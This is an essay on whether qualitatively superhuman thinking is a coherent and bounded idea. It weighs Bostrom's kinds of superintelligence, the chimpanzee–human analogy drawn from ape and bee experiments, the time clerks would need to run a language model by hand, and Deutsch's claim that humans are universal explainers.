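# Whether Qualitatively Superhuman Thinking Is a Coherent and Bounded Idea

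## What "qualitatively superhuman" could mean

Qualitatively superhuman thinking arrives at ideas or plans that no number of fast humans could find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Machines could meet that definition by thinking much as people do, but far faster or in enormous numbers. They could also meet it by thinking of things that people would miss no matter how many of them worked on the problem. It isn't obvious that the second possibility makes sense, since people have kept finding new things for as long as they have looked. It is also unclear how far thinking could improve beyond the best human performance.

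The difference matters because people who argue that AI is dangerous sometimes show that there could be many fast copies of a system, then assume that the copies would devise strategies humans couldn't imagine, which is a separate claim. Holden Karnofsky distinguishes the two in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. The argument he calls "standard" relies on a system that makes better plans than humans could imagine. His own argument requires only systems of roughly human ability. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

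In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse claim within a few lines that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem, and that there is no principled reason why AI could not overtake the best humans in insight and creativity. They support the claim about insight with the examples of Ramanujan and Einstein, who outshone graduate students with similar calculating ability. This is the right kind of support, because spending thousands of lifetimes on a problem does not show greater insight. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) accuses Bostrom of a comparable shift, using "intelligence" to mean the whole range of human abilities in one premise, a single measurable quantity in another, and skill at prediction and planning in a third.

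### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. An example from his book, quoted on the website organism.earth, describes an emulation (a software copy of a brain) running ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, it would do nearly six years of human thinking in five hours.

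A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. Companies and academic fields also combine many intellects, but they fall well short of this definition. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, if well organised, would be a better example.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's description of a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", which is close to circular. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes it more concretely as a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no better or faster at the things humans can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have some cognitive capacity with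 people who lack it. For example, someone with no ear for melody does not acquire one by thinking about tunes for a few more years. The hard question is whether there are capacities that every human lacks.

The guide compares this to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. More minds probably add nothing that greater speed does not. A collective has to split its task into parts and spend effort on communication between them, so *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a comparably fast single mind could do at least as well. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, but a fast enough mind could try different approaches in turn.

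The boundary between speed and quality is blurred. Hutter (2012) observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a thinker who speeds up relative to the world has more time to reflect on each observation and should make better decisions. Extra speed therefore produces some of what looks like quality, but only if the thinker's method uses the time well. Many AI algorithms improve with more computation and then, on complicated learning problems, level off below the best possible result. Once a thinker's method has levelled off, running faster doesn't improve its results, and a difference in quality could show.

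Bostrom also distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. A mind's direct reach covers the tasks it can do itself. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it can do by first building something better. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could in time produce the others. For example, if a team of fast humans can build a quality superintelligence that solves a problem, the solution is within the team's indirect reach. So a discovery beyond all fast humans has to mean one beyond their direct reach. Arguments that go from fast copies to unimaginable plans leave out a step, because the copies might get there but would first have to build the better mind, which takes time and may not work.

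### Which humans, and when

A claim that a mind is superhuman needs an imagined group of people to compare it with, and must state the group's size, time and tools. Otherwise the standard could be anything from one person with a pencil, who is easy to beat, to all of humanity with a million years, which might be impossible to beat. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, proposes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. That is the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, and the labour comes to a few hundred thousand person-years. The system should also finish perhaps ten times sooner.

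The year 2010 is somewhat arbitrary, but the comparison needs a fixed year because the human standard rises as tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, as Genewein and colleagues point out, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first building a superintelligence and then letting it solve the task. If this indirect reach counted as direct, nothing could ever be superhuman. They judge that ten years from a 2010 start is too little time for the group to do this. The year also can't be too early, because an engineering student with a laptop would count as superhuman at many tasks when compared with the experts of 1710.

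Fixing the date leaves open whether the comparison group may use thinking machines it builds after that date. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, so people who started with only the tools of 2010 produced a superhuman Go player within six years. A comparison group told to play Go well might do the same, and it is unclear whether the program's moves would then count as the group's own. A stricter comparison would allow the group every tool that existed at the start but no thinking machine that it builds along the way.

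Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that doesn't depend on a date, under which a system would count as superintelligent once it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They set this definition aside because it raises the bar and makes it easy to forget that somebody must still direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

Outperforming the DeepMind group is not in itself evidence of qualitatively superhuman thinking, because numbers and speed could also explain it. The report allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and finds it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would count as ASI. Karnofsky's copies would do roughly a thousand times as much work as the DeepMind group within their one year, though no copy would be cleverer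 than a person. Testing for quality would require enlarging the human group, speeding it up, and checking whether the machine still did better.

Present AI systems might do badly on such a test. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, a member of their team, that systems which learn mainly from human writing may be unable to get beyond human concepts. Their superhuman results would then come solely from speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model that had learned only from pre-Newtonian science would reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment at the scale they describe. People needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, so a human group with ten years would probably fail as well.

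### Three readings of "humans could not find it"

How large may the human group grow, and how long may it work? Different answers turn "humans could not find it" into different claims:

- **In-principle reading:** the comparison group could never find the idea, whatever time and materials it had.
- **Practical reading:** the group could not find the idea within any realistic time and resources.
- **Comprehension reading:** humans could not understand the idea even after somebody showed it to them.

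Bostrom's talk of tasks that humans cannot do "in practice" fits the practical reading.

An example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, meets one reading but not another. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run water from the nearby river over some surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. If tens of thousands of the best scholars and craftsmen of the time had ten years to invent one, they would almost certainly fail, so the air conditioner meets the practical reading relative to them. It fails the in-principle reading because people with no better brains eventually did invent it.

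Whether people can comprehend an idea depends on how much help they get when they are shown it. Arbital's householders see only a sketch, with no working machine and nobody to explain it. A patient teacher with a working machine could probably get them to understand. An idea fully meets the comprehension reading only if people would still fail to understand it with that kind of help.

The in-principle reading is very hard to satisfy. People with unlimited time and paper could write out every possible book of a given length, including any plan that fits in one, and could carry out by hand any program that a machine runs. They would still need to recognise the right book, so a defender of the in-principle reading probably has to fall back on comprehension. The practical reading is the one that matters when an opponent can act this year on a plan that humans would need a million years to find.

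Surprise is a weaker criterion than any of these. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital notes that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making them, so a weaker player must sometimes fail to predict it. But people can also fail to predict a system that is less competent than they are, if it searches among options that humans have trouble handling. This could explain most anecdotes about AI doing surprising things. A strange move is poor evidence of quality unless it also turns out to be good.

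### Ceiling and headroom

Whether superhuman thinking is bounded is two questions. Does a task have a ceiling, a best performance that no mind could exceed with the given information and resources? And how much headroom is there between the best human performance and that ceiling?

Hutter illustrates the first with games. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that people can learn, so they can reach the ceiling. Even the most intelligent machine can only draw against someone who knows the basics. Chess has a ceiling too, because a player could in theory search every line to the end of the game. That search is far too long to carry out, so players can only get closer to perfect play without reaching it.

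Hutter and Shane Legg defined a score for general intelligence between zero and one, and an idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. That maximum may mean less than it seems to, because Hutter shows that a change of scale can remove the upper limit. If a chess program's skill is *I*, with *I* = 1 for perfect play, it can also be measured by 1/(1 − *I*). Skills of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the numbers can rise without limit, although the programs' ranking stays the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since an extra 0.001 looks like a tiny gain in intelligence, but he allows that a tiny margin might decide which nearly perfect agents survive, much as split seconds decide races.

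Bostrom makes the best-known argument that there is room above human intelligence. He argues that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled that niche because they got there first. The first species to cross a threshold need not be far beyond it. This is a decent reason to doubt that humans are at the top, but it doesn't measure how far below the top they are. For a particular task the distance may be zero, as in noughts and crosses. Hutter also expects a good deal of room above humans, but he cannot rule out that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, since behaviour that once looked irrational often makes sense once the right goal is identified.

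We also can't work out from the laws of nature how far thinking could surpass the human level. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any mind, including the speed of light, the finite precision of measurements, experiments that run only in real time, and problems that no computer can solve. They concede that the list hardly helps to predict whether an ASI could, for example, cure ageing. Many of the mathematical limits concern exact solutions or worst cases, and approximate methods often do very well with a small fraction of the computation, as when computers play superb but imperfect chess.

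How far intelligence can rise above the human level also affects how much people could understand of superhuman minds. If intelligence has a ceiling and humans are not far below it, minds at the ceiling differ from one another only in speed and in the information they have. Hutter argues that people could then understand what such minds do by recording it and playing it back in slow motion. He thinks humans are unlikely to be that close to the ceiling.

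## Chimpanzees and humans

A familiar argument for the possibility of quality superintelligence starts from apes. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No number of chimpanzees, however fast they thought, would find general relativity.
2. Humans are not at the top of the range of possible minds.
3. Therefore some possible minds stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, and those minds would find things that no number of fast humans could find.

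In an early version of the argument, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought a sped-up human mind would be superhuman only in a weak sense, but allowed that the dog might do better if somebody cleverly rewired its mind first. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, attributed humanity's dominance to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to muscles or teeth. His later remark about the stupidest possible species supports the second premise.

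Natural history comes fairly close to the experiment in the first premise, which nobody has run. The ancestors of chimpanzees and humans split about six million years ago. If only 100,000 chimpanzees had been alive at any time since then, they would have lived about 600 billion chimpanzee-years, roughly a million times the labour of the DeepMind group of experts. The chimpanzees had no organisation and no interest in physics, so this evidence is weaker than a direct test, but it makes the practical reading of the premise easy to believe. The in-principle reading is shakier because humans, another branch of the same family, discovered general relativity after their brains had changed, so the premise has to hold chimpanzee brains fixed.

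The premise also has to state what the chimpanzees know at the start. Einstein inherited Newton's physics and other people's geometry. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) remark in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* that no human could split the atom from scratch within a lifetime, or even conceive of doing so. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years without writing down an equation, and in that time they produced no more physics than chimpanzees did. The first premise therefore compares animals that inherit little knowledge with a man who inherited a great deal, and this difference may explain some of the gap between them.

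### Tests on apes and children

One way to reduce the influence of cultural inheritance is to test humans who haven't received much of it yet. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had no schooling and could not read. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward when its container moved, or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution from a demonstration.

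The researchers wanted to distinguish between two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the apes on every task. If humans have evolved a special talent for learning from one another, the children should have outscored the apes on the social tasks and matched them on the rest. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
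|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

This result supports the special talent less clearly than it seems to, because the tie on the physical tasks averages very different results. Chimpanzees did far better than children at using a stick to fetch something out of reach (0.74 against 0.23). Children did better at three tasks that required working out a cause before acting, such as telling from a noise where the reward was (0.85 against 0.61). Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctive human ability may therefore be a grasp of unseen causes in general, with other people's intentions as a special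 case. Such an ability would be more relevant to physics than a talent for imitation.

The age difference also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a child who tied with them had reached the same level in a quarter of the time. According to an article from UC Davis, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who led the research, concluded that humans are not "generally smarter". That is a fair conclusion about two-year-olds, but by adulthood humans are far ahead on physical problems too. The experiment can't separate the effects of schooling from those of continued brain growth.

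Chimpanzees sometimes do better than adult humans. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touchscreen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared for as little as 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to explore the screen, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, did this with about 79% accuracy and clearly beat nine university students at the two shortest durations. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

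Ayumu had practised for many sessions before the measurements and the students had not practised at all, which may explain why he seemed to have a capacity that adult humans lack. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two people are a small sample, but enough to show that humans can reach that accuracy. It is also easy to mistake a lack of practice for a lack of capacity when a machine beats people at a task they have never trained for.

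### More of the same brain

In Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain "basically a primate brain" and puts the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex at 16 billion in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain also has the mass expected for a primate with its number of neurons, and the expected balance between the cortex and the rest of the brain. If humans had an entirely new kind of mind, one might expect them to have an unusual brain.

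Human neuron counts are uncertain. The usual figure of 86 billion for the whole brain comes from four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure, although his own laboratory produced the lower counts.

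Estimates for the cortex vary even more. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that found 7.2 to 14.4 billion, 10 to 25 billion, and 14.7 to 32 billion neurons in different people. Taken at face value, these figures mean a human cortex could have anywhere from slightly more neurons than a chimpanzee's to almost five times as many.

Neuron counts are a poor guide to ability. Orangutans have more cortical neurons than chimpanzees by Herculano-Houzel's figures, yet they did worse on the physical tasks. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, about three times the human total, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, possibly because of specialised control of the senses and movement. At most, the counts support the claim that a moderately larger amount of ordinary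 primate cortex accompanied the change from apes to humans who can do physics.

### What no individual could invent

The biological concept of a zone of latent solutions comes much closer to "no number of individuals could find it". In 2009 Claudio Tennie and colleagues proposed that every species has such a zone, the set of behaviours that its members can each work out alone, given the right materials, motivation and opportunity. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, contrast these with behaviours that depend on copying, which nobody would come up with on a "cultural island", cut off from the behaviour and from the earlier behaviours that led to it. Shakespeare's works depend on copying in this sense, because a person who had never encountered them would not write them again.

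Tennie and colleagues think that ape culture consists largely or entirely of latent solutions, which are behaviours that each ape can work out for itself. In their view, a chimpanzee that sees a companion cracking nuts may take an interest in the stones, but it works out the technique on its own. They compare this with a variant of the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. In the ordinary game, errors build up until the message is unrecognisable. In the variant, each player passes on only a tap on the shoulder, and a separate helper whispers the original sentence to each person. The sentence comes through almost unchanged, although no player has copied it from another.

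Some evidence fits this picture well. Chimpanzees used nut-cracking tools 4,300 years ago for the same actions as today. If they had learned the technique by copying, copying errors alone should have produced some drift over that time, though a technique that is already hard to improve might also stay the same. Wild chimpanzees also use sticks to scoop algae. Bandini and Tennie (2017), in *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, gave the materials for scooping to captive chimpanzees that had never seen it done, and the behaviour reappeared.

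The zone limits individuals, and whether a larger group can get past it depends on copying. If chimpanzees can copy one another, one may start where another stopped. Otherwise, a million chimpanzees make a million attempts at the same small set of solutions. The philosophers Ramsey and Meneganzin point out that a group can innovate even when no single member does, because one animal can produce a novelty and others can retain it. So the argument about fast chimpanzees depends partly on whether an ape can learn from another ape something that it could not have found alone.

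Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 suggest that it can. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) left a puzzle box with each of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and release the drawer. None of them did this in three months, although both groups once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. The boxes stayed for another eight months without close monitoring, and the researchers never found a ball inside.

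The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Within two months 14 more chimpanzees had learned to work the box, each after seeing at least nine successes. But another chimpanzee, Renate, was present for 406 successes and never succeeded herself.

Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could move a red tab to uncover sugar solution. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for a total of 36 or 72 hours and never opened one. The researchers could not train a demonstrator until they added a temporary reward for the first step. Yet five of 15 bees that foraged alongside trained demonstrators learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for that step.

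These animals could use a solution that they had failed to find. The practical reading and the comprehension reading therefore give different results even for insects, at least if using a solution counts as a modest kind of comprehension. If a bee can follow a solution it could not find, we should expect people to be able to follow many ideas they would never have had. But in both experiments humans supplied the solution, by designing the box and training the first animals. Chimpanzees have not been shown to build up such a solution themselves, and 66 animals over eleven months are a small comparison group.

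Primatologists still disagree about how much this weakens Tennie's hypothesis. Whiten (2024), in *Diverse species readily acquire copies of novel actions from others*, collects more than 20 studies in which mammals, birds, fish and insects learned from others what none had achieved alone. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Scientific American that he hoped the debate was over. But van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions themselves or only learned which objects mattered.

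A similar dispute concerns an experiment in which wild chimpanzees had nuts and stones for over a year but never cracked a nut. In *Refocusing the Debate*, Tennie and Call (2024) reply that those chimpanzees clearly didn't want the nuts. Call is one of van Leeuwen's co-authors, so the two sides are not far apart.

Newer work suggests that the zone is hard to measure. In 2026 researchers gave bumblebees a problem they could solve by rolling a ball under a flower on the ceiling and climbing onto the ball. Ars Technica's *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) describes the result as the first demonstration of spontaneous problem-solving in an insect. KEYT reports that 75% of the bees that had already encountered both the ball and the flower in simpler settings succeeded, while all the bees that had never encountered the ball failed. An experimenter who had tested only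 the inexperienced bees would have concluded that the species could not solve the problem.

### Accumulated knowledge and the ability to accumulate it

On the cultural account of human success, much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans consists of knowledge that people have accumulated. Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich are its best-known defenders. Henrich points to European explorers who starved in places where local people, with no better brains, fed their families. Herrmann and colleagues, including Tomasello, even say that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

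If this is right, the analogy supports quality superintelligence less than it seems to. Humans would have surpassed chimpanzees mainly by pooling the work of many minds over many generations, which is closer to a collective superintelligence than to a single mind with a new power. The natural next step would then be something like Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies, sharing what they learn much faster than people can. They might far surpass us without having any thought that a person couldn't have had.

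One could reply that chimpanzees can't accumulate knowledge in this way, which is itself a cognitive difference. The sanctuary apes in the 2007 study had grown up in close contact with people and still did poorly on the social tasks. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a tournament between learning strategies, in which strategies that included attempts to improve existing behaviour generally did poorly unless the attempts were well timed. Judging when an improvement is worth the effort plausibly takes abilities that are rare in animals, and language and teaching may be necessary too.

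It is less clear that accumulation is unique to humans. Thornton and Mesoudi define cumulative culture as the step-by-step improvement of innovations over successive rounds of social learning, and find compelling evidence of it in other species. For example, homing pigeons found more efficient routes when researchers repeatedly replaced one member of each pair, although a single pigeon could in theory have found the same routes. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* uses a stricter definition, in which accumulation leads to behaviour that no single person could invent. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of definition.

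In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) think the key difference between human and animal culture is that human culture is open-ended, and that this has a cognitive basis. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex, and chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). But animal cultures affect a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human culture keeps spreading into new ones. Morgan and Feldman's view is consistent with the physicist David Deutsch's claim that humans have crossed a final threshold.

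The cultural account and the reply to it are compatible. A small change in the ability to copy, teach or combine ideas could have had an enormous effect as thousands of generations built on earlier ideas. The gap between individual human and chimpanzee minds might then be much smaller than the gap between general relativity and a termite-fishing stick.

### A ladder or a threshold

Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if a step like the one from chimpanzees to humans can happen again. There might be many levels of mind, each able to find things that no number of minds at the level below could find. Or there might be a single threshold, such as the ability to build on ideas without limit, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. Minds beyond the threshold could still differ hugely in speed, memory and reliability, but enough people with enough time could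 make up for those differences. The second premise could then be true, with humans very far from the top of the range, and the conclusion would still be false.

Bostrom's remark about the stupidest possible species suggests that intelligence above the human level is possible, but the claim that there is a second threshold above that level would need its own argument.

The evidence from brains is consistent with both views. If a moderate increase in ordinary cortex accounts for the difference between apes and physicists, another increase might produce minds as far beyond physicists as physicists are beyond apes. But the first increase might equally have carried one lineage across the only threshold there is. Comparing more species does not help much, because they aren't evenly spaced along a single scale. Orangutans did worse than chimpanzees on the physical tasks and equally well on the social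 ones, while the children matched chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did far better on the social ones. Extrapolating from these results to a mind above the human level would be rash.

The analogy makes quality superintelligence a coherent idea. One kind of mind can differ from another in ways that the lesser mind could not make up for in practice with greater numbers or speed, and humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly an example. But the gap between chimpanzees and us is no evidence of another gap above us. Any species that can ask whether there is one has already crossed whatever threshold asking requires, so it would see a gap below it whether or not there was another above it.

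Better evidence would have to come from a task at which a different mind succeeded while many people kept failing, even with plenty of time, practice and background knowledge. A lack of practice or background knowledge misled researchers about Ayumu's memory and might have misled them about the bees. Experiments on animals cannot supply this better evidence, because it requires a mind that is better than ours at something.

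## A person carrying out a program by hand

Even if a machine found something that crowds of people had kept missing, one could still deny that its thinking was qualitatively superhuman, because a program is only a list of simple instructions. A patient person with pencil and paper could follow the same instructions and get the same answer, though extremely slowly.

Before electronic computers existed, a "computer" was somebody who calculated for a living, and thousands of people did this work. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that does what such a person does when working by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a rote method, which logicians call an "effective" method:

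1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. If nobody makes a mistake, it produces the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

Turing's thesis is that his machines can carry out every effective method. The converse, that every program for a Turing machine is an effective method, matters more here and is easier to establish. It means that a person can work through any such program by hand. Turing also showed that one machine can imitate any other if it has a written description of the other machine. In computing, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory is called universality, and a person with enough paper has it too.

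So if "humans could never find it" means only that humans could never produce the result, it isn't true of any computable result. Uncomputable problems don't change this, because the limits on what can be computed apply to AI programs as much as to clerks. Turing and Alonzo Church each proved, for example, that no effective method can decide, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable.

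### How long the clerks would need

A hypothetical language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, writes one word-fragment at a time. The usual estimate, also used in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), is that each fragment takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 200 billion in all. At ten seconds per operation, one clerk working by hand without sleep would need about 63,000 years for one fragment. A billion clerks who divided the work perfectly would need about 33 minutes.

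The clerks cannot divide the work perfectly, because some steps have to wait for others. A model works in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Erdil counts four large matrix multiplications in a standard layer that must happen in sequence, so a model with 80 layers has 320 stages. In a model of this size, each number a stage produces is a sum of roughly 10,000 products. The clerks can work out all the products at once, but must then add them in pairs, add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on for 14 rounds. Each stage therefore takes at least 150 seconds, and all 320 take more than 13 hours. Most of the clerks would be idle for most of that time, and hiring more would not shorten it.

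| Output | One clerk | A billion clerks, perfect division | A billion clerks, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word-fragment | 63,000 years | 33 minutes | 13 hours |
| An answer of 1,000 fragments | 63 million years | 23 days | 18 months |
| A million fragments of reasoning | 63 billion years | 63 years | 1,500 years |

These figures leave out the time spent passing slips of paper around. Erdil finds that communication delays between chips grow with the number of chips, so that beyond a certain point extra chips slow a model down, whatever the budget. An office of clerks would have the same problem. Even very careful clerks, making one error per million operations, would make 200,000 errors per fragment. A second clerk could repeat every operation and catch nearly all of them, but this would double the labour.

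The group of experts in the DeepMind definition of superintelligence has a few hundred thousand person-years of working time. If they used all of that time to run this model by hand, they would produce about five word fragments.

The clerks also start with a finished model, and producing that model is most of the achievement. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per fragment of text as running the model. If the training text contained two trillion fragments, a billion clerks dividing the work perfectly would need about 380 million years to train the model. When clerks produce a new idea by running a program that somebody else gave them, it is hard to say that they discovered the idea.

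The figures show only that being able to execute any program doesn't, in practice, help a person keep up with a machine. People may still be able to reach the same ideas in their own way. A mathematician wouldn't imitate a language model's arithmetic, just as a chess player doesn't imitate a chess program's.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the much stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, an AI could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not have a thought that people could never understand.

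In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argues that a brain can run any program, so only speed and memory limit it, and people can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He applies this even to special-purpose parts of the brain. If somebody were born without the part responsible for mathematical insight, a device could replace it by computing the electrical and chemical signals through which that part communicates with the rest of the brain.

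The software side concerns whether the human way of thinking can reach every explanation. Deutsch argues in another interview, Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), that no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than the human one. He contrasts it with biological evolution, which can produce a trait only if every step toward it yields a viable organism. Bombardier beetles could gradually evolve the ability to squirt boiling water at their enemies because even cold water is some use and warmer water is better. No other species has evolved the ability to make a campfire, because there is no such thing as a partly working campfire. People can imagine the finished fire first and then work through steps that are useless on their own.

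This is a good reason to think that humans have crossed an important threshold. But Deutsch goes too far when he says that supposing a more powerful way of creating knowledge means invoking the supernatural. A mind that found the right explanation on its tenth guess, where people would need ten million, would break no law of nature. Deutsch could reply that both minds would eventually reach the same explanations, but that addresses only what they can explain in principle.

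Deutsch guesses that somebody could transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the gap between apes and people is mostly in software, and the hardware argument that brains are universal can't show whether there is better software than ours.

More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, a level at which people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks Deutsch whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, except in people with brain damage, only their existing ideas and interests prevent it. Patel thinks a simpler explanation is that some people are less capable, and points out that identical twins who grow up apart have similar IQs. Deutsch replies that some unknown feature of how adults treat children could produce the same correlation.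 Whoever is right, universality evidently allows enormous differences in what people achieve.

### Borrowed tools and better equipment

Deutsch's argument relies on people using tools to gain speed and memory. A review of his book on Fourmilab describes humans as able to explain everything, either by persisting or by building the tools they need, which might eventually include "intellectually transcendent" descendants. This description treats indirect reach, in Bostrom's sense, as if it were direct. A person whose thinking ran mostly on added hardware might no longer belong in the human comparison group.

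In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that no artificial general intelligence could exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker replies that such a machine can do everything only with arbitrary amounts of time and computing power. Deutsch thinks the machine would mainly lack knowledge, and the two agree that much of this knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. This limits how far any mind could get ahead of people in science, but it matters less in subjects such as mathematics, where progress is possible without experiments.

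*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, makes a similar objection by comparing minds with computers. Nearly all computers are universal in theory, but they are not equally capable, because their speed and memory determine what they can do in practice.

Some people who accept universality conclude that "superintelligence" can only mean ordinary intelligence with better equipment. They argue that an AI with a vast memory and thousands of parallel trains of thought would still only be thinking, just as a crane that lifts more than a person can is still only lifting. On this view, the last threshold was the ability to represent anything in language and mathematics. An ant's nervous system might be a universal computer in theory, but nobody can teach an ant to use it as one.

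However, better equipment can change which ideas are available. Suppose that a discovery depends on noticing a connection between details in geology, contract law and protein chemistry. Experts in the three fields could each know one of the details and never have a reason to mention it to the others. A mind that knew all three might see the connection at once. People could follow its reasoning afterwards, but a very large group of specialists might still never find the connection themselves. That would be enough for quality superintelligence in the practical sense, even if the thinking was of an ordinary kind.

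### Producing an answer without understanding it

In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each does small calculations on binary numbers and passes the results to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the story as a forerunner of the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back correct answers without understanding the questions or the answers.

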